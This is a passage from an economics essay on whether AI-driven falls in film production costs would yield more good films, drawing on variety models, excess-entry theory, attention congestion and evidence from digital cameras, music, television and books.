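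The formula tends to overstate the value of variety. Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, trace the problem to the model's random tastes. The model draws each person's taste for each work separately, so every new work differs from the others in an entirely new way, and the market never gets crowded. If the second thousand films in the example were exact copies of the first thousand under new titles, the formula would still show a gain of 60%.

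Bajari and Benkard (2003), in *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand*, proved that no product in such a model has a perfect substitute, however many products there are. They cite a logit estimate that the arrival of the minivan was worth $7,414 to the average American buyer of a vehicle that sold for $8,722. A tenth of consumers would supposedly have paid more than $20,000 just to have the option. In the model, nearly everyone also becomes a buyer as the number of products grows. In the film example, the share of people who watch something rises from 48% to 65% when the catalogue doubles, whereas Netflix's total viewing has risen by about 2% in a year.

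Researchers can reduce the problem with a nested logit model, which allows a person's tastes for different works to be correlated. Its parameter σ runs from 0, where it matches the plain model, towards 1, where the works are perfect substitutes. Reimers and Waldfogel use 0.443 for books, while Aguiar and Waldfogel prefer 0.751 for songs. In the earlier example, where 48% of people initially watch something, doubling the number of equally good works raises the value by 31% with the σ for books and 13% with the σ for songs, compared with 60% in the plain model. Ackerberg and Rysman's criticism also applies to nested models, so even these gains may be too high. The comparison between the random and the ordinary long tail is more reliable, since Aguiar and Waldfogel found that it barely depends on σ.

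All of this measures only what viewers gain. Caves uses the phrase "art for art's sake" for the fact that artists value doing the work itself and will accept less money for it than they could earn elsewhere. Reimers and Waldfogel likewise include other "gratifications" among an author's reasons to write a book. If G is the most that a maker would give up for the satisfaction of having made a film, the film goes ahead when

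R + G ≥ F + M

A film-maker who expects $20,000 in revenue and would accept a $50,000 loss to see her film exist will make it if the total cost is $60,000, but not if it is $200,000. At $60,000 she loses $40,000 and still considers herself better off. Cheap tools should lead to many more films like hers, which benefit their makers even if only friends and relatives watch. Most will lower the average, but because nobody can predict a film's audience perfectly, a few will find one that their makers didn't expect.

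### Fifty films for $100 million

Valenzuela's proposal is a bet on this reasoning. Let p be the chance that any one of the 50 films becomes a hit. The chance that a film misses is 1 − p, so if the films succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 50 miss is (1 − p)^50. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^50

| p | At least one hit | Expected number of hits |
|---|---|---|
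| 0.5% | 22% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 64% | 1 |
| 5% | 92% | 2.5 |

If the single $100 million film had a 50% chance of becoming a hit, the 50 small films would be more likely to produce at least one hit whenever p was above 1.4%, which seems like a low threshold.

One hit may not pay for the other 49 films, however. De Vany and Walls point out that the right comparison is between the whole range of returns on n films costing Z each and the range of returns on one film costing n × Z. Suppose a hit is a film that grosses at least $50 million, as they define it, and that hits follow the Pareto curve they estimated. The average hit then grosses about $105 million, and the studio keeps about half. At p = 5% the 50 films bring in about $131 million from hits, which covers the $100 million of production. At p = 0.5% they bring in about $13 million. If marketing costs another $2 million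 per film, the studio needs p to be about 7.6% to break even on hits alone. (The misses would earn something too, and so would later sales to streaming services, so the true figure is lower.)

In De Vany and Walls's sample, about 8% of films grossed more than $40 million, and the Pareto curve implies that around 5% passed $50 million. Films in the sample had an average budget of $11.8 million in 1982–84 dollars, or nearly $40 million today. So 5% is roughly the success rate of ordinary studio films, and p for a $2 million film will be that high only if AI lets it compete with films costing about twenty times as much.

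The sample includes some cheap successes. *The Brothers McMullen* grossed 417 times its production cost and *El Mariachi* 292 times. But most films with such tiny budgets disappeared within a few weeks, and even *The Brothers McMullen* made a gross profit of only about $3 million. *Waterworld* cost $175 million and opened on more than 2,000 screens, while *Home Alone*, which had a much smaller budget and no stars, grossed nearly four times as much.

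Across the whole sample, an extra $10 million of budget was associated with a chance of a hit about four percentage points higher. The figure dropped below one point once De Vany and Walls controlled for how long a film ran and how widely it opened. Part of the link between budget and success must also come from producers spending more on projects they already think are good. *Empirical Generalizations on the Impact of Stars on the Economic Success*, which pools 61 studies, concludes that researchers greatly overestimate the effect of stars on box office if they ignore this kind of selection. If the same is true of budgets, cutting a film's budget would hurt its chances less than the raw figures suggest.

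Other factors lower p. A studio making 50 films instead of one has to go down to its 50th-favourite project, which will be noticeably worse on average than its favourite if its executives can forecast about as well as the record labels. Caves also describes the O-ring property, which means that one bad ingredient can ruin a whole film. It is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a film needs ten things to go right and each has an independent 90% chance, all ten go right 35% of the time. If AI makes the visual effects certain to be good, the figure rises only to 39%, because the script, the acting and the editing can still fail. But if poor effects were nearly always what made a cheap science fiction film fail, fixing them could multiply its chances.

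The independence assumption is also favorable to the studio. If the same few executives choose all 50 films and the same video model generates them, audiences may tire of the look of all 50 at once. In the extreme case where the films succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one hit is p, however many the studio makes.

Cheap attempts can also be versions of a single film. David Ellison, the head of Skydance, says that AI can test 15 to 20 versions of the same film (Barmack, 2026, *David Ellison's AI Plan*). Twenty versions of one story will differ less than 20 stories, so the best of them is less likely to be a surprise hit. But the studio pays for marketing only once, and it can show people something close to a finished film before it commits that money, which eases the problem that Caves described. Valenzuela's studio could similarly make 50 films, test them all and advertise only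 the best five, for $110 million in total instead of $200 million. This depends on test audiences being a decent guide to the public. If they were a very good guide, "nobody knows" would have stopped being true long ago.

Even if smaller budgets don't lower p, it may fall when other studios copy the strategy. If the market has room for 20 hits a year, however many films come out, then with 400 releases p is 5%, and a studio with 50 films has a 92% chance of at least one hit. If rivals copy the strategy and releases rise to 4,000, p falls to 0.5% and the same studio's chance falls to 22%, although its films are no worse. A fixed number of hits is the pessimistic extreme. If some of the new films lead people to watch more, the number of hits will grow and p will fall by less.

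## Economic theory: why extra films can add little

The previous section ended with rival studios copying one another, which lowered each studio's chance of a hit even though its films were no worse. Economists have found several ways this crowding can happen. In some models viewers run out of time to watch, and in others they tire of searching for something good. In another model, producers spend the savings on films they were already making, so the extra films never appear.

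### A fixed number of hours

The simplest model assumes that people will watch H hours a year however many titles there are. In this section, let r be the revenue from one hour of viewing and N the number of titles. If all titles get an equal share of the hours, each earns rH/N. Producers keep entering as long as that is more than the production cost, so entry stops when

rH / N = F, which means that N = rH / F

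Suppose people watch a billion hours at $1 an hour and a film costs $10 million. The market supports 100 films with 10 million hours each, and producers spend $1 billion in total. If that cost falls to $1 million, the market supports 1,000 films with a million hours each. Producers still spend $1 billion, and people still watch a billion hours.

Marketing makes the result less extreme, because a new film has to cover F + M. The lower half of the table splits the same $10 million evenly between production and marketing, and cuts only the production cost.

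| | F | M | Films | Hours per film | Total production | Total marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marketing, before | $10m | 0 | 100 | 10m | $1bn | 0 |
| No marketing, after | $1m | 0 | 1,000 | 1m | $1bn | 0 |
| With marketing, before | $5m | $5m | 100 | 10m | $500m | $500m |
| With marketing, after | $0.5m | $5m | 182 | 5.5m | $91m | $909m |

In the last row, production cost falls tenfold, but the number of films less than doubles, and producers spend most of the savings on advertising.

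Real audiences are very unequal, and in one respect this makes the model's results worse. Suppose there are ten times as many films and the new ones vary in appeal just as the old ones did, so that every film's audience shrinks to a tenth. If viewing hours follow the Pareto curve that De Vany and Walls fitted to box-office revenue, the number of films above any given high figure falls by about 88%. A film now reaches that figure only if it would once have had ten times that audience, and only about 1.2% of the films that used to reach it were that popular. Ten times as many films therefore produce only about 12% as many above the figure. This is worse than the result in the previous section, where the number of hits stayed fixed, because here the hits' audiences shrink too. Measured against the typical film, though, there are ten times as many hits as before, and the average film still earns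 back its cost.

The obvious weak point is the assumption that H never changes. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) uses a formula in which engagement, measured in "likes", grows with the number of works, but less than proportionally. The same formula works for hours if H grows in proportion to N^e, where N is the number of titles and e is between 0 and 1. A tenfold fall in F then multiplies the number of titles by 10^(1/(1−e)). With e = 0.1, there are about 13 times as many titles and people watch 29% more. With e = 0.5, there are 100 times as many titles and people watch ten times as much.

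In both cases, each title still ends up with a tenth of its old audience. Producers keep entering until the revenue from a title's audience only just covers its cost, so extra viewing increases the number of titles the market can support but not the average audience per title.

Judging by the slump in American series that Walla reported, e would be close to zero. But e may be higher for a lasting change than when measured over a few years, while viewers can still turn to older series. Revenue per hour can also fall. *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2015) gives an elasticity that suggests each 10% increase in listening to American radio lowers the price advertisers pay per listener by about 5%.

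### When a new film takes its audience from other films

Extra films can still be worth having when people spend the same total hours watching, as in the first section's example of the town. Dixit and Stiglitz set out the trade-off in 1977. Making fewer products saves on fixed costs but gives people less variety. The question is whether producers who decide for themselves will strike the right balance.

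Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, explain why they usually won't. A producer who brings out a new film looks only at its own profit, which leaves out two effects on other people. The effect on everyone together is

the film's profit − the income other films lose + the value to viewers beyond what they pay

Suppose a film costs $2 million and earns $2.5 million, but $2.3 million of that comes from people who would otherwise have watched something else. The producer makes $500,000 and goes ahead, while other producers lose $2.3 million. Unless viewers enjoy the film by at least $1.8 million more than they pay for it, the film leaves people worse off overall. (This treats the cost of showing a film to one more viewer as zero, which is nearly true for streaming.)

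If all the products were identical, the last term would be zero and too many firms would enter. In Mankiw and Whinston's example with standard assumptions about competition, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. The excess entry wastes only 7.8% and 3.8% of the market's potential value, respectively, and the waste keeps shrinking as the cost of entry falls, which seems reassuring for cheap films.

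But they prove that the waste disappears only if competition drives the price down towards the cost of serving one more customer. In another example, firms act as a cartel and sell the same total amount however many of them there are. New firms enter until entry costs use up the entire profit, and half of the market's potential value is lost even when the cost of entry is close to zero. The fixed-attention model is similar, because total viewing stays the same and producers spend rH in total whatever a film costs. Whether cheap films would avoid this waste depends on whether r falls as they multiply. It might fall on an open platform with millions of uploaders, but a few large subscription services have no obvious reason to cut their prices when they add titles.

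The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a film costs $2 million, and a million people would each get $3 of enjoyment from it, but the producer can collect only $1.50 from each. Nobody makes the film, although it is worth $3 million to viewers. The economist Michael Spence worked out this case in 1976, and under his assumptions about demand, free entry always produces too little variety. Mankiw and Whinston show that other, equally reasonable assumptions reverse his result. Spence expected too many products when they are close substitutes. *Monopolistic competition and optimum product selection* (Nocco, Ottaviano and Salto, 2017) quotes him as writing that entry then doesn't enlarge the pie much but "just divides it into more pieces".

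In Nocco and colleagues' model, the market tends to offer too much variety when it is large, entry is cheap, each unit costs little to produce and the products are close substitutes. Cheap AI films on a worldwide streaming service fit at least the first three conditions. The main disagreement is over whether the films are close substitutes.

The logit formula from the previous section makes this more precise. Leave out the option of doing something else, since total hours are fixed, and let all the films be equally good. The value of the choice to viewers is then a constant plus

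s × log N

where s is an amount of money that is larger the more the films differ from one another in viewers' eyes. One more film adds about s/N, so it is worth making as long as s/N is above F, which means up to N = s/F. Producers carry on until N = rH/F. There are too many films if rH is larger than s, and too few if s is larger than rH.

F cancels out of that comparison, so if the market made five times too many films before AI, it will still make five times too many afterwards, though the total will be ten times larger. Viewers still gain, because a tenfold fall in F adds s × log 10, or about 2.3s, to the value they get. If s is 20% of what people spend on films, as it is when the market makes five times too many, the gain is worth 46% of that spending. If s is 2%, the gain is worth under 5%. Both figures are probably too high, because the logit formula overstates the value of variety.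 Still, the example shows that cheaper production can benefit viewers even when the market makes too many films.

Radio is one of the few industries where economists have tried to measure excess entry. Listeners don't pay, stations earn money by selling advertising, and their costs are the same however many people tune in. Berry and Waldfogel (1999), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, estimated how listening and revenue changed with the number of stations, and inferred the stations' costs from the fact that no further station had found it worthwhile to enter. They put the loss to stations and advertisers from excess entry at 45% of the industry's revenue.

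That figure leaves out the value of programming to listeners. According to the 1996 version of *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, which covered 135 American metropolitan areas, advertisers paid 4.5 cents per hour of listening. The existing number of stations would be about right if additional programming were worth a little over three times that to listeners, or roughly 14 cents an hour, which is a plausible value for an hour of entertainment.

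The 1999 estimate also treated all stations as equally good substitutes. Berry and colleagues later accounted for differences in format (such as rock or news) and quality, using data for 2001. On these data, the old method still gave about four times too many stations, while the new one gave about twice too many. So differences between stations explain much of the apparent excess, but not all of it. In most formats, closing 50–60% of the stations would maximise the gains of stations and advertisers. The researchers also tried several ways of valuing listeners' enjoyment in money and concluded that there were probably still too many stations.

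Business stealing leads to excess because each entrant ignores the audience it takes from others, but a company that owns many radio stations considers what a new one would take from the rest. Berry and colleagues recall that the wave of mergers after the Telecommunications Act of 1996 reduced the number of new stations and increased the variety of programming. Owners who bought competing stations tended to make them less alike so that they wouldn't share an audience. Netflix has the same incentive, because a new film that only draws subscribers away from its other films earns it nothing extra. The excess should therefore be smallest at services that commission their own films and largest on open platforms, where uploaders gain from a view even if it would otherwise have gone to someone else's film.

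### Finding a film among more films

Besides taking viewers from one another, extra films can make the good ones harder to find. Suppose a service has 1,000 films and a subscriber would like 200 of them. Cheap production raises the total to 10,000, of which she would like 500. If she picks films at random and gives each one ten minutes, she needs 50 minutes on average to find one she likes in the old catalogue and 200 minutes in the new one, even though it has more than twice as many films she would like. The previous section's argument that viewers care about the 100th-best film, not the average one, assumes that they can tell which film that is.

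Anderson and de Palma (2009), in *Information congestion*, study a similar problem with junk mail and telephone sales calls. People decide how much attention to give these messages based on their average usefulness. When sending is very cheap, senders add messages that hardly anyone wants, the average falls, and people stop reading even the messages they would have liked. Raising the cost of sending can lead people to read more. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, explains that this can work because when sending costs something, the screening is done by senders, who know what is in their messages.

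Applied to film, this means that high production costs were a filter that AI removes. But they were a much cruder filter than Van Zandt's, because film producers can't predict well who will like a film.

Cheaper production can also drive up marketing costs. Anderson and de Palma (2010), in *Shouting to be heard in advertising*, show that a rise in the total number of messages can lead each sender to send more of its own to get noticed. Each would prefer that everyone sent fewer, so a higher cost per message can leave all of them better off. In the first section's terms, M would rise as F falls. The table above kept M at $5 million, which may be too low for a market with many more films to advertise.

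Two recent models deal with the same problem for online content, and one of them has an explicit condition for collapse. In Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, m creators each make one work per period, well or badly, and earn the same amount per view either way. Each viewer watches a fraction σ of the works. She can pick them at random for nothing, or pay a cost c to seek out the good ones, each of which is worth d more to her than a bad one. Nobody bothers to choose, and so no creator bothers to make anything good, if

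m × σ × (1 − σ) × d < c

Suppose a viewer watches 20 of 1,000 films and a good film is worth $1 more to her than a bad one. The left side is then $19.60, and it rises to $19.96 if there are 10,000 films and she still watches 20. So in this model more titles alone don't cause a collapse. A collapse happens if choosing becomes harder, which search tools and recommendations can help prevent. The risk therefore comes more from platforms that pay by the view and recommend badly than from cheap production. Even when choosing is worthwhile, though, a market that starts with few good works and few choosy viewers can stay that way.

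*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* is the most direct attempt to show that cheap AI content can make people worse off. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, give a person who buys a work the satisfaction

θq − p − β × log(1 + ηD)

where q is the work's quality, θ is how much this person cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the nuisance of clutter. It grows with D, the volume of AI-made content, and η only sets the scale. The important number is β, which measures how much clutter bothers people.

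They argue that above a critical value of β, called β*, total welfare falls as the cost of AI-made content falls towards zero, even though prices also fall. Cheaper AI content means more of it, and the clutter hurts everyone, including people who only want human-made work. If the clutter harms these people more than lower prices help them, some stop buying altogether, and their loss outweighs the gains of those who like the cheap content. They prove that β* exists but give no formula for it. In their simulations, welfare rises steadily with the volume of AI content when β is 0.5 and falls sharply when β is 2.5 or higher. For values in between, it rises and then falls.

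In Zhang and Zhang's baseline, where β is 2.0, AI raises the share of consumers who buy anything from 14.4% to 48.2%, more than quadruples consumer surplus, and increases total welfare by 261%. They chose 2.0 because it produces the rise and fall, not because anyone had measured it, so we can't use the simulations to determine which side of the threshold a real film market is on.

The model also leaves out most of what the optimists care about. It assumes everyone agrees on which works are better, so there are no niche films that a few people love. Zhang and Zhang cap the quality of AI-made content at 65% of the best human work, which rules out an AI-made hit. They also treat human and AI production as separate choices, whereas most films that use the tools combine the two. Only AI content causes clutter in the model, though dull human-made videos can do so too. The model also assumes that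 clutter affects someone whose home page is full of good suggestions as much as someone who searches from scratch.

Putting variety back in gives a rough threshold. If each viewer gains s × log N from choice, with s now measured per person, and loses about β × log N to clutter, then extra films help when s is above β and hurt when it is below. Because both terms are logarithms, the threshold is the same however many films there already are. I wouldn't rely heavily on this result, because a service can hide unwanted films almost entirely. The logarithm also implies that the first AI works cause the most annoyance per title, but people seem more likely to ignore the first few and object to a flood.

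Chaimanowong's model concerns the mix of films, not their number. Creators either make their own kind of work at some cost, or take a free random draw from whatever an AI model tends to produce. These draws cluster, so some niches fill up and others empty. Suppose half of all viewers want comedies and half want thrillers, and each group's engagement is the square root of its share of viewers times its share of films. Total engagement is highest when films are split evenly. If 90% of the films are comedies, it is about 11% lower with the same number of films. The model fits people who post whatever the tool gives them, but it fits film-makers poorly, because they choose the story and have a reason to avoid crowded genres.

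### When producers spend the savings

The models above assume that a cheaper film stays cheap. The economist John Sutton gave a reason to doubt this. In some industries, a firm improves its product mainly by spending more on fixed costs, such as research, rather than on each unit. A firm that spends heavily can offer everyone a better product at little extra cost per customer, and rivals have to match it or leave. A bigger market makes these firms spend more but need not bring in more of them. Waterman (2004), in *The Effects of Technological Change on the Quality and Variety of Information*, illustrates the difference with Berry and Waldfogel's comparison of newspapers and restaurants. A better meal costs more for every diner, so larger cities have more restaurants. Better reporting costs the same however many people read it, so larger cities have better newspapers but not many more of them.

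Films are like newspapers in this respect. Waterman illustrates what happens when inputs become cheaper with a film that consists entirely of explosions. The first explosion brings in $10,000, the second adds $4,142, the third $3,178 and the fourth $2,680. At $6,000 each, the producer buys one. If the price halves to $3,000, the producer buys three for $9,000, so the film costs 50% more to make.

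In Waterman's formulas for a single film, the producer spends a fixed share of revenue on explosions, whatever each one costs. If 1% more explosions bring 0.2% more viewers, the share is 20%. When explosions get cheaper, the producer buys more of them, which raises the film's revenue and therefore the amount spent on explosions. A tenfold fall in their price raises spending on them by 78% if the share is 20%, and by 13% if it is 5%. In a version with both explosions and stars, the producer also hires more stars when explosions get cheaper, because each star is worth more in a more spectacular film. This would push up the above-the-line pay that AI doesn't reduce.

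When several producers compete, the number of films doesn't change. Each film is better and costs more to make, and viewers pay more for it, but the higher cost exactly offsets the extra revenue, which leaves no room for new producers. If total viewing hours and prices are fixed instead, the producers are in an arms race. A film's share of the audience depends on how its effects compare with those of its rivals, so if every film has ten times as many effects, the shares stay the same and no producer can spend less without risking its audience.

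Something similar happened in animation after Pixar's *Toy Story* came out in 1995. The trade press expected a computer-animated film to cost about $80 million, compared with $150 million for a hand-drawn one. But between 1998 and 2002 the average computer-animated film cost $89.7 million, while the average hand-drawn one cost $46.9 million. Disney's *Dinosaur* cost $200 million. Studios used the cheaper technique to make their most ambitious films. Computer-animated films made up 27% of the major animated releases in that period and earned 51% of the box office.

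However, animated films also rose from 2.1% of major releases in 1988–97 to 5.9% in 1998–2002, which Waterman's competitive model doesn't predict. Other studios had entered the market to challenge Disney, which drove up animators' pay, so some of the rise in costs came from competition rather than technology. The longer record is also mixed. Between 1975 and 2002, the average cost of a major-studio film rose almost 19-fold, from $3.1 million to $58.8 million, while the number released each year rose by only 59%. Part of the cost increase was inflation, and Waterman attributes much of the rest to new income from pay television and video, and to stars' fees.

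If Netflix puts its AI savings into better films, as Sarandos has suggested, viewers may well prefer that to more titles. In Waterman's model, the market makes more than twice as many films as would be best and spends too little on each, so putting savings into quality is an improvement. Berry and colleagues found the opposite in radio. In 80–95% of areas with any high-quality stations, making one of them low-quality would have been a clear gain. But their calculation again leaves out listeners, who benefit from higher quality.

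Waterman's argument assumes that producers can improve a film by using more of whatever has become cheaper. He accepts that this doesn't hold for cameras, since using twenty where two would do doesn't improve a film. He also notes that low-budget films gain most from savings of this kind. In a comparison of two hypothetical budgets for the same film, below-the-line costs took 70% of a $4.8 million version and 40% of a $79.2 million one. Generative tools can have both effects, because a studio can always use them to make a battle scene bigger, and people without a studio can use them to make one for the first time. The same tools could therefore make expensive films more expensive and lead to many more very cheap ones.

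The balance should also differ by genre. Waterman suspected that technology had for decades been shifting Hollywood's spending towards action films, and asked, "What can special effects do for a first kiss?" Effects help a war film or a fantasy much more than a romance, so the producer of a romance is more likely to keep whatever AI saves.

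## What happened when digital cameras and online distribution cut costs

Film has already been through one large fall in costs, so we can compare the theories with what happened. Before 2000, a professional film camera cost about $250,000. By 2008, a $2,000 camera could shoot high-definition video of professional quality. In the same decade, iTunes, Netflix and Amazon began to sell or stream films that few cinemas would have shown. F and the distribution part of M, as defined in the first section, therefore fell in the same period.

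The economist Joel Waldfogel, who co-wrote several of the studies in the last two sections, has done much of the research on what followed. His *Cinematic Explosion* (2015) describes how Edward Burns made *Newlyweds* in 2011 for $9,000 with a Canon camera and three lenses. Burns had already directed one of the cheap successes in De Vany and Walls's sample, *The Brothers McMullen*, without a digital camera. After 2008, many other people could try making films that cheaply.

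### More films, most of them barely seen

Waldfogel counted American features and documentaries in IMDb, an online film database. There were a few hundred in 1980, about 2,000 a year just before 2000, and nearly 7,000 in 2012. The growth came from outside the major studios, which released between 150 and 250 films a year throughout and fewer in 2012 than in any year since the late 1980s.

IMDb can also grow because people get better at listing obscure films. As a check, Waldfogel looked at submissions to the Sundance Film Festival, which charges a fee. They rose 57%, from 1,285 in 2004 to 2,021 in 2008, so the growth in films seems to be real, even if it is smaller than IMDb's listings suggest.

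Most of these films reached almost nobody. Of the roughly 6,000 American films of 2010, cinemas showed 534. By late 2013, Netflix was streaming 1,058 of them, and Amazon, which had the least restrictive policy of any large outlet, was selling 1,230, or about a fifth. Of the 2,900 American features of 2012, only 916 had a review from any of the hundreds of reviewers IMDb tracks, who include people with obscure blogs.

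A very low threshold for finding an audience is that five IMDb users have rated the film. About 1,500 films from 2000 had passed it by August 2013, and about 2,400 from each year since 2005. The number of films that somebody watched therefore rose by about 60%, but it levelled off just as production took off. (The latest films had had less time to collect ratings, which explains some of this.)

The gains were clearest among films of middling popularity. Waldfogel ranked each year's films by number of user ratings and sampled those in roughly 800th to 1,000th place. In the early 1990s, none of the sampled films had a review from a critic on IMDb's list. Since 2005, about 60% have had one. *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* (Waldfogel, 2017) reports that the number of films available through cinemas, Amazon, Netflix or iTunes also at least doubled between 2000 and 2010.

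### Whether there were more good films

Rotten Tomatoes, a website that turns critics' reviews into a score out of 100, lists the top 100 films of each year. Between 1993 and 2012, the 100th film never scored higher than 87, so Waldfogel could compare years by counting the films that scored at least 87. There were about 35 a year between 1993 and 1999. The number had doubled by 2003, averaged about 80 after that, and reached 100 in 2012.

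Critics loved more films as production rose, which seems to support the theory that more attempts produce more good films. But most of the improvement had happened by 2003, before $2,000 cameras and the steepest rise in production. Rotten Tomatoes also started in 1998 and collected reviews of older films afterwards, so it may have missed some that would have qualified.

Critics' scores are also only a rough guide to what audiences like. Among 6,890 films on the review website Metacritic, ordinary users rated films 0.4 points higher out of ten, on average, for every ten points more that critics gave them out of 100. The relationship is reliable, but critics' scores explained only 28% of the variation in users' scores.

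Waldfogel's other measure uses television schedules. Channels show old films less than recent ones, so he looked for release years whose films got more airtime than their age would predict. He collected 82,517 film showings from archived listings for 2009–13 and calculated what share of each year's showings went to each release year. He then used a regression to separate the effect of a film's age from the effect of its release year. At the same age, films from 2000 got about 2.7 times as much airtime as films from 1990.

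That figure is for all of a year's films together, and the number of American features rose from about 500 to 1,200 over the same decade, so airtime per feature hardly changed. This is still good for viewers, because channels choose what to show and found more than twice as much worth showing. The index fell for films made after 2006, when production was growing fastest, but stayed above its level before the mid-1990s. Streaming services may have been competing with the channels for recent films by then.

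### Hits from outside the major studios

To see whether any of the extra films succeeded, Waldfogel measured how many successful films came from independents, which he used as a stand-in for projects that studios expected to fail. Independents' share of the American box office rose from about 20% in 2005 to more than 40% in 2012, and their share of the weekly top 20 DVD lists rose from 20% in 2000 to 50% in 2012. On the streaming service Vudu, independents made about 15% of the 50 most popular films from each year up to 2005, and 40% of those from 2010.

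These figures overstate how many hits the old system would have missed. Waldfogel counted a film as independent if none of eight major studios had produced it. By that test, Lionsgate's *The Hunger Games*, one of the biggest hits of 2012, was independent, although it cost around $80 million and didn't depend on cheap cameras. Independents also had 25–30% of the box office in the early 1990s, so part of the later rise was a recovery. Independents' share of the films that critics liked best rose from 40% to about 80% between 1990 and 2000 and has barely changed since.

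So 40% is best read as an upper limit. Budgets show more directly who entered. In *Changing the channel*, Benner and Waldfogel (2023) found that digitization brought many very low-budget films that attracted little commercial attention. They also found growth in what they call the "middle tail" of films, which have budgets between $100,000 and $10 million, aim at smaller audiences, and are released online instead of in cinemas. Most of these films came from newcomers. Valenzuela's $2 million films would fall in this range, so the middle tail is probably their closest precedent.

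An economics text, *Digitalization and the Filmed Entertainment Industry*, argues that film has split into blockbusters and niche titles, with hardly anything left in between. The two accounts are compatible if the films that disappeared were the studios' mid-budget ones, which cost well over $10 million.

### Which songs would have been missing

Costs fell similarly in music, where the data are much better. The record industry estimated that releasing a new artist's album the traditional way cost about $1 million. With digital tools, an artist can record a passable song on a computer and put it on iTunes for about $10. File sharing helped to cut American music sales by more than half after 1999, but the number of new releases still tripled.

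Aguiar and Waldfogel's estimate that the random long tail was worth nearly 20 times the ordinary one depends on which songs labels would have rejected at the old cost. Using yearly sales of digital singles in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries, they inferred each song's appeal from its market share with a logit model. They then forecast that appeal from information a label could have had before release, such as the artist's label, past sales, genre, home country and years of recording. Since the number of releases had tripled, they assumed that the third with the best forecasts would have come out anyway, and removed the rest, about 90,000 songs.

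Without those songs, American listeners would have lost $10.1 million of consumer surplus in 2011, about 20 times the $0.5 million they would have lost without the two-thirds that sold worst. If we add the industry's revenue and subtract its costs, the losses are $71.7 million and $6.2 million, a ratio of about 12.

Labels surely knew more about their artists than the researchers did. When Aguiar and Waldfogel added artificial information to their forecast, so that it explained 43% of the variation in appeal instead of 32%, the ratio dropped to 7.6. The ratio can also be large when the gain is small. Songs outside the 100,000 most popular made up less than 5% of sales, so listeners would have lost very little without the worst sellers, and 20 times that loss is only $10 million in a $7 billion market.

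That sum covers only songs from 2011 and assumes that listeners could still choose from more than two million older ones. Counting the extra songs from every year since 2000 raises it to about $43 million, or roughly 14 cents per American. The true figure may be higher, because Apple probably priced songs below the most profitable level to help sell its devices. If demand was half as sensitive to price as assumed, the gain would double.

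They left out the time listeners spend looking for good songs, which matters a great deal in the models of search and clutter in the previous section. They justify this by arguing that independent labels' share of best-selling albums could hardly have risen from about 12% to 35% between 2000 and 2010 if good new music was getting lost.

Waldfogel thinks finding songs people like may even take less listening than it used to. If a radio station with 100,000 listeners plays a song ten times to learn whether they like it, the test takes a million listens. A streaming service can test the song on a few people with suitable tastes. The argument is weaker for films, because it may take an hour to judge a film but only a minute to judge a song.

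### Films, television and books compared

Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, repeated the exercise for films, television series and books, with rougher data. He used the number of IMDb users who had rated a film or series in place of its sales, and estimated book sales from positions on the *USA Today* list of 150 best sellers. He forecast each title's success from information such as genre, cast, budget, publisher or the author's past sales. Then he assumed how many titles would have come out without digitization, kept that many with the highest forecasts, and measured how much of the audience went to the rest.

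| | Variation the forecast explained | Titles a year without digitization (assumed) | Audience share of the other titles | Random long tail compared with ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 57% | 250 | about 10% | 3.8 times |
| Television series | 11% | 100 | about 50% | 12.9 times |
| Best-selling books | 22% | 1,500 | about 10% | 8.6 times |

Film was the most predictable of the three, despite Goldman's slogan. De Vany and Walls could explain only 12% of the variation in films' profits, but this is consistent with Waldfogel's result because a film's budget is a good guide to its audience size but not to its profit. Waldfogel's sample also ranged from tiny productions to blockbusters, and it is easy to predict that a blockbuster will have more viewers than a film like *Newlyweds*.

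The film result is the least encouraging in the table for the optimists, though still positive. Films that looked unpromising drew about 10% of the audience, whereas the same number of the least-watched films drew under 3%. Waldfogel converts the 10% into about $6.3 billion a year of American film revenue. I think this overestimates what digitization added. The figure of 250 is roughly how many films the industry used to release, but film-makers were already making 1,200 American features in 2000. The films ranked between 250th and 1,200th in the forecast presumably account for much of the 10%, and many of them might have been made without digitization.

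The new films also probably took most of their revenue from other films. In 2017 dollars, American film and video companies took in $85.8 billion in 2002 and $88.6 billion in 2017, a rise of 3% while the number of films more than tripled.

Television is the strongest example of increased production leading to more shows that people watch. The number of new American series a year rose from about 100 in 2000 to more than 250, and about half of the audience in Waldfogel's 2015 data went to series beyond the 100 most promising. Users' ratings of each year's 25 best new shows also rose sharply. But cheap cameras can't explain much of this, because the growth of cable and then streaming gave producers many more places to sell a series. The broadcast networks' and HBO's share of the best-rated shows was already falling well before 2000.

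### Did viewers spread out or crowd together?

Independents' rising share of revenue suggests that audiences spread out over more producers. Whether they spread out over more titles is less clear, and some studies found the opposite. *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?* (Tan, Netessine and Hitt, 2017) used large datasets from the film rental industry and found that as the choice of titles grew, every film lost customers. Hits lost fewer than niche titles did, so their share of rentals rose.

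An earlier version by Tan and Netessine suggests that new titles appeared much faster than customers could discover them, which is the search problem described in the previous section. It also found no evidence that niche titles suited people's tastes any better than popular ones, and only a small number of heavy users tended to explore them. However, these customers were choosing from a growing catalogue, which isn't quite the same as film-makers producing more films.

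South Korean cinemas replaced 35mm film with digital files between 2006 and 2016, which made it easier to change what each screen showed. Yang, Anderson and Gordon, in *Digitization and Flexibility*, found that cinemas used this flexibility both to show a wider variety of films and to give more screens to the most popular one. According to the published version of the paper, these benefits took at least four years to appear, and variety in the larger cinemas fell at first.

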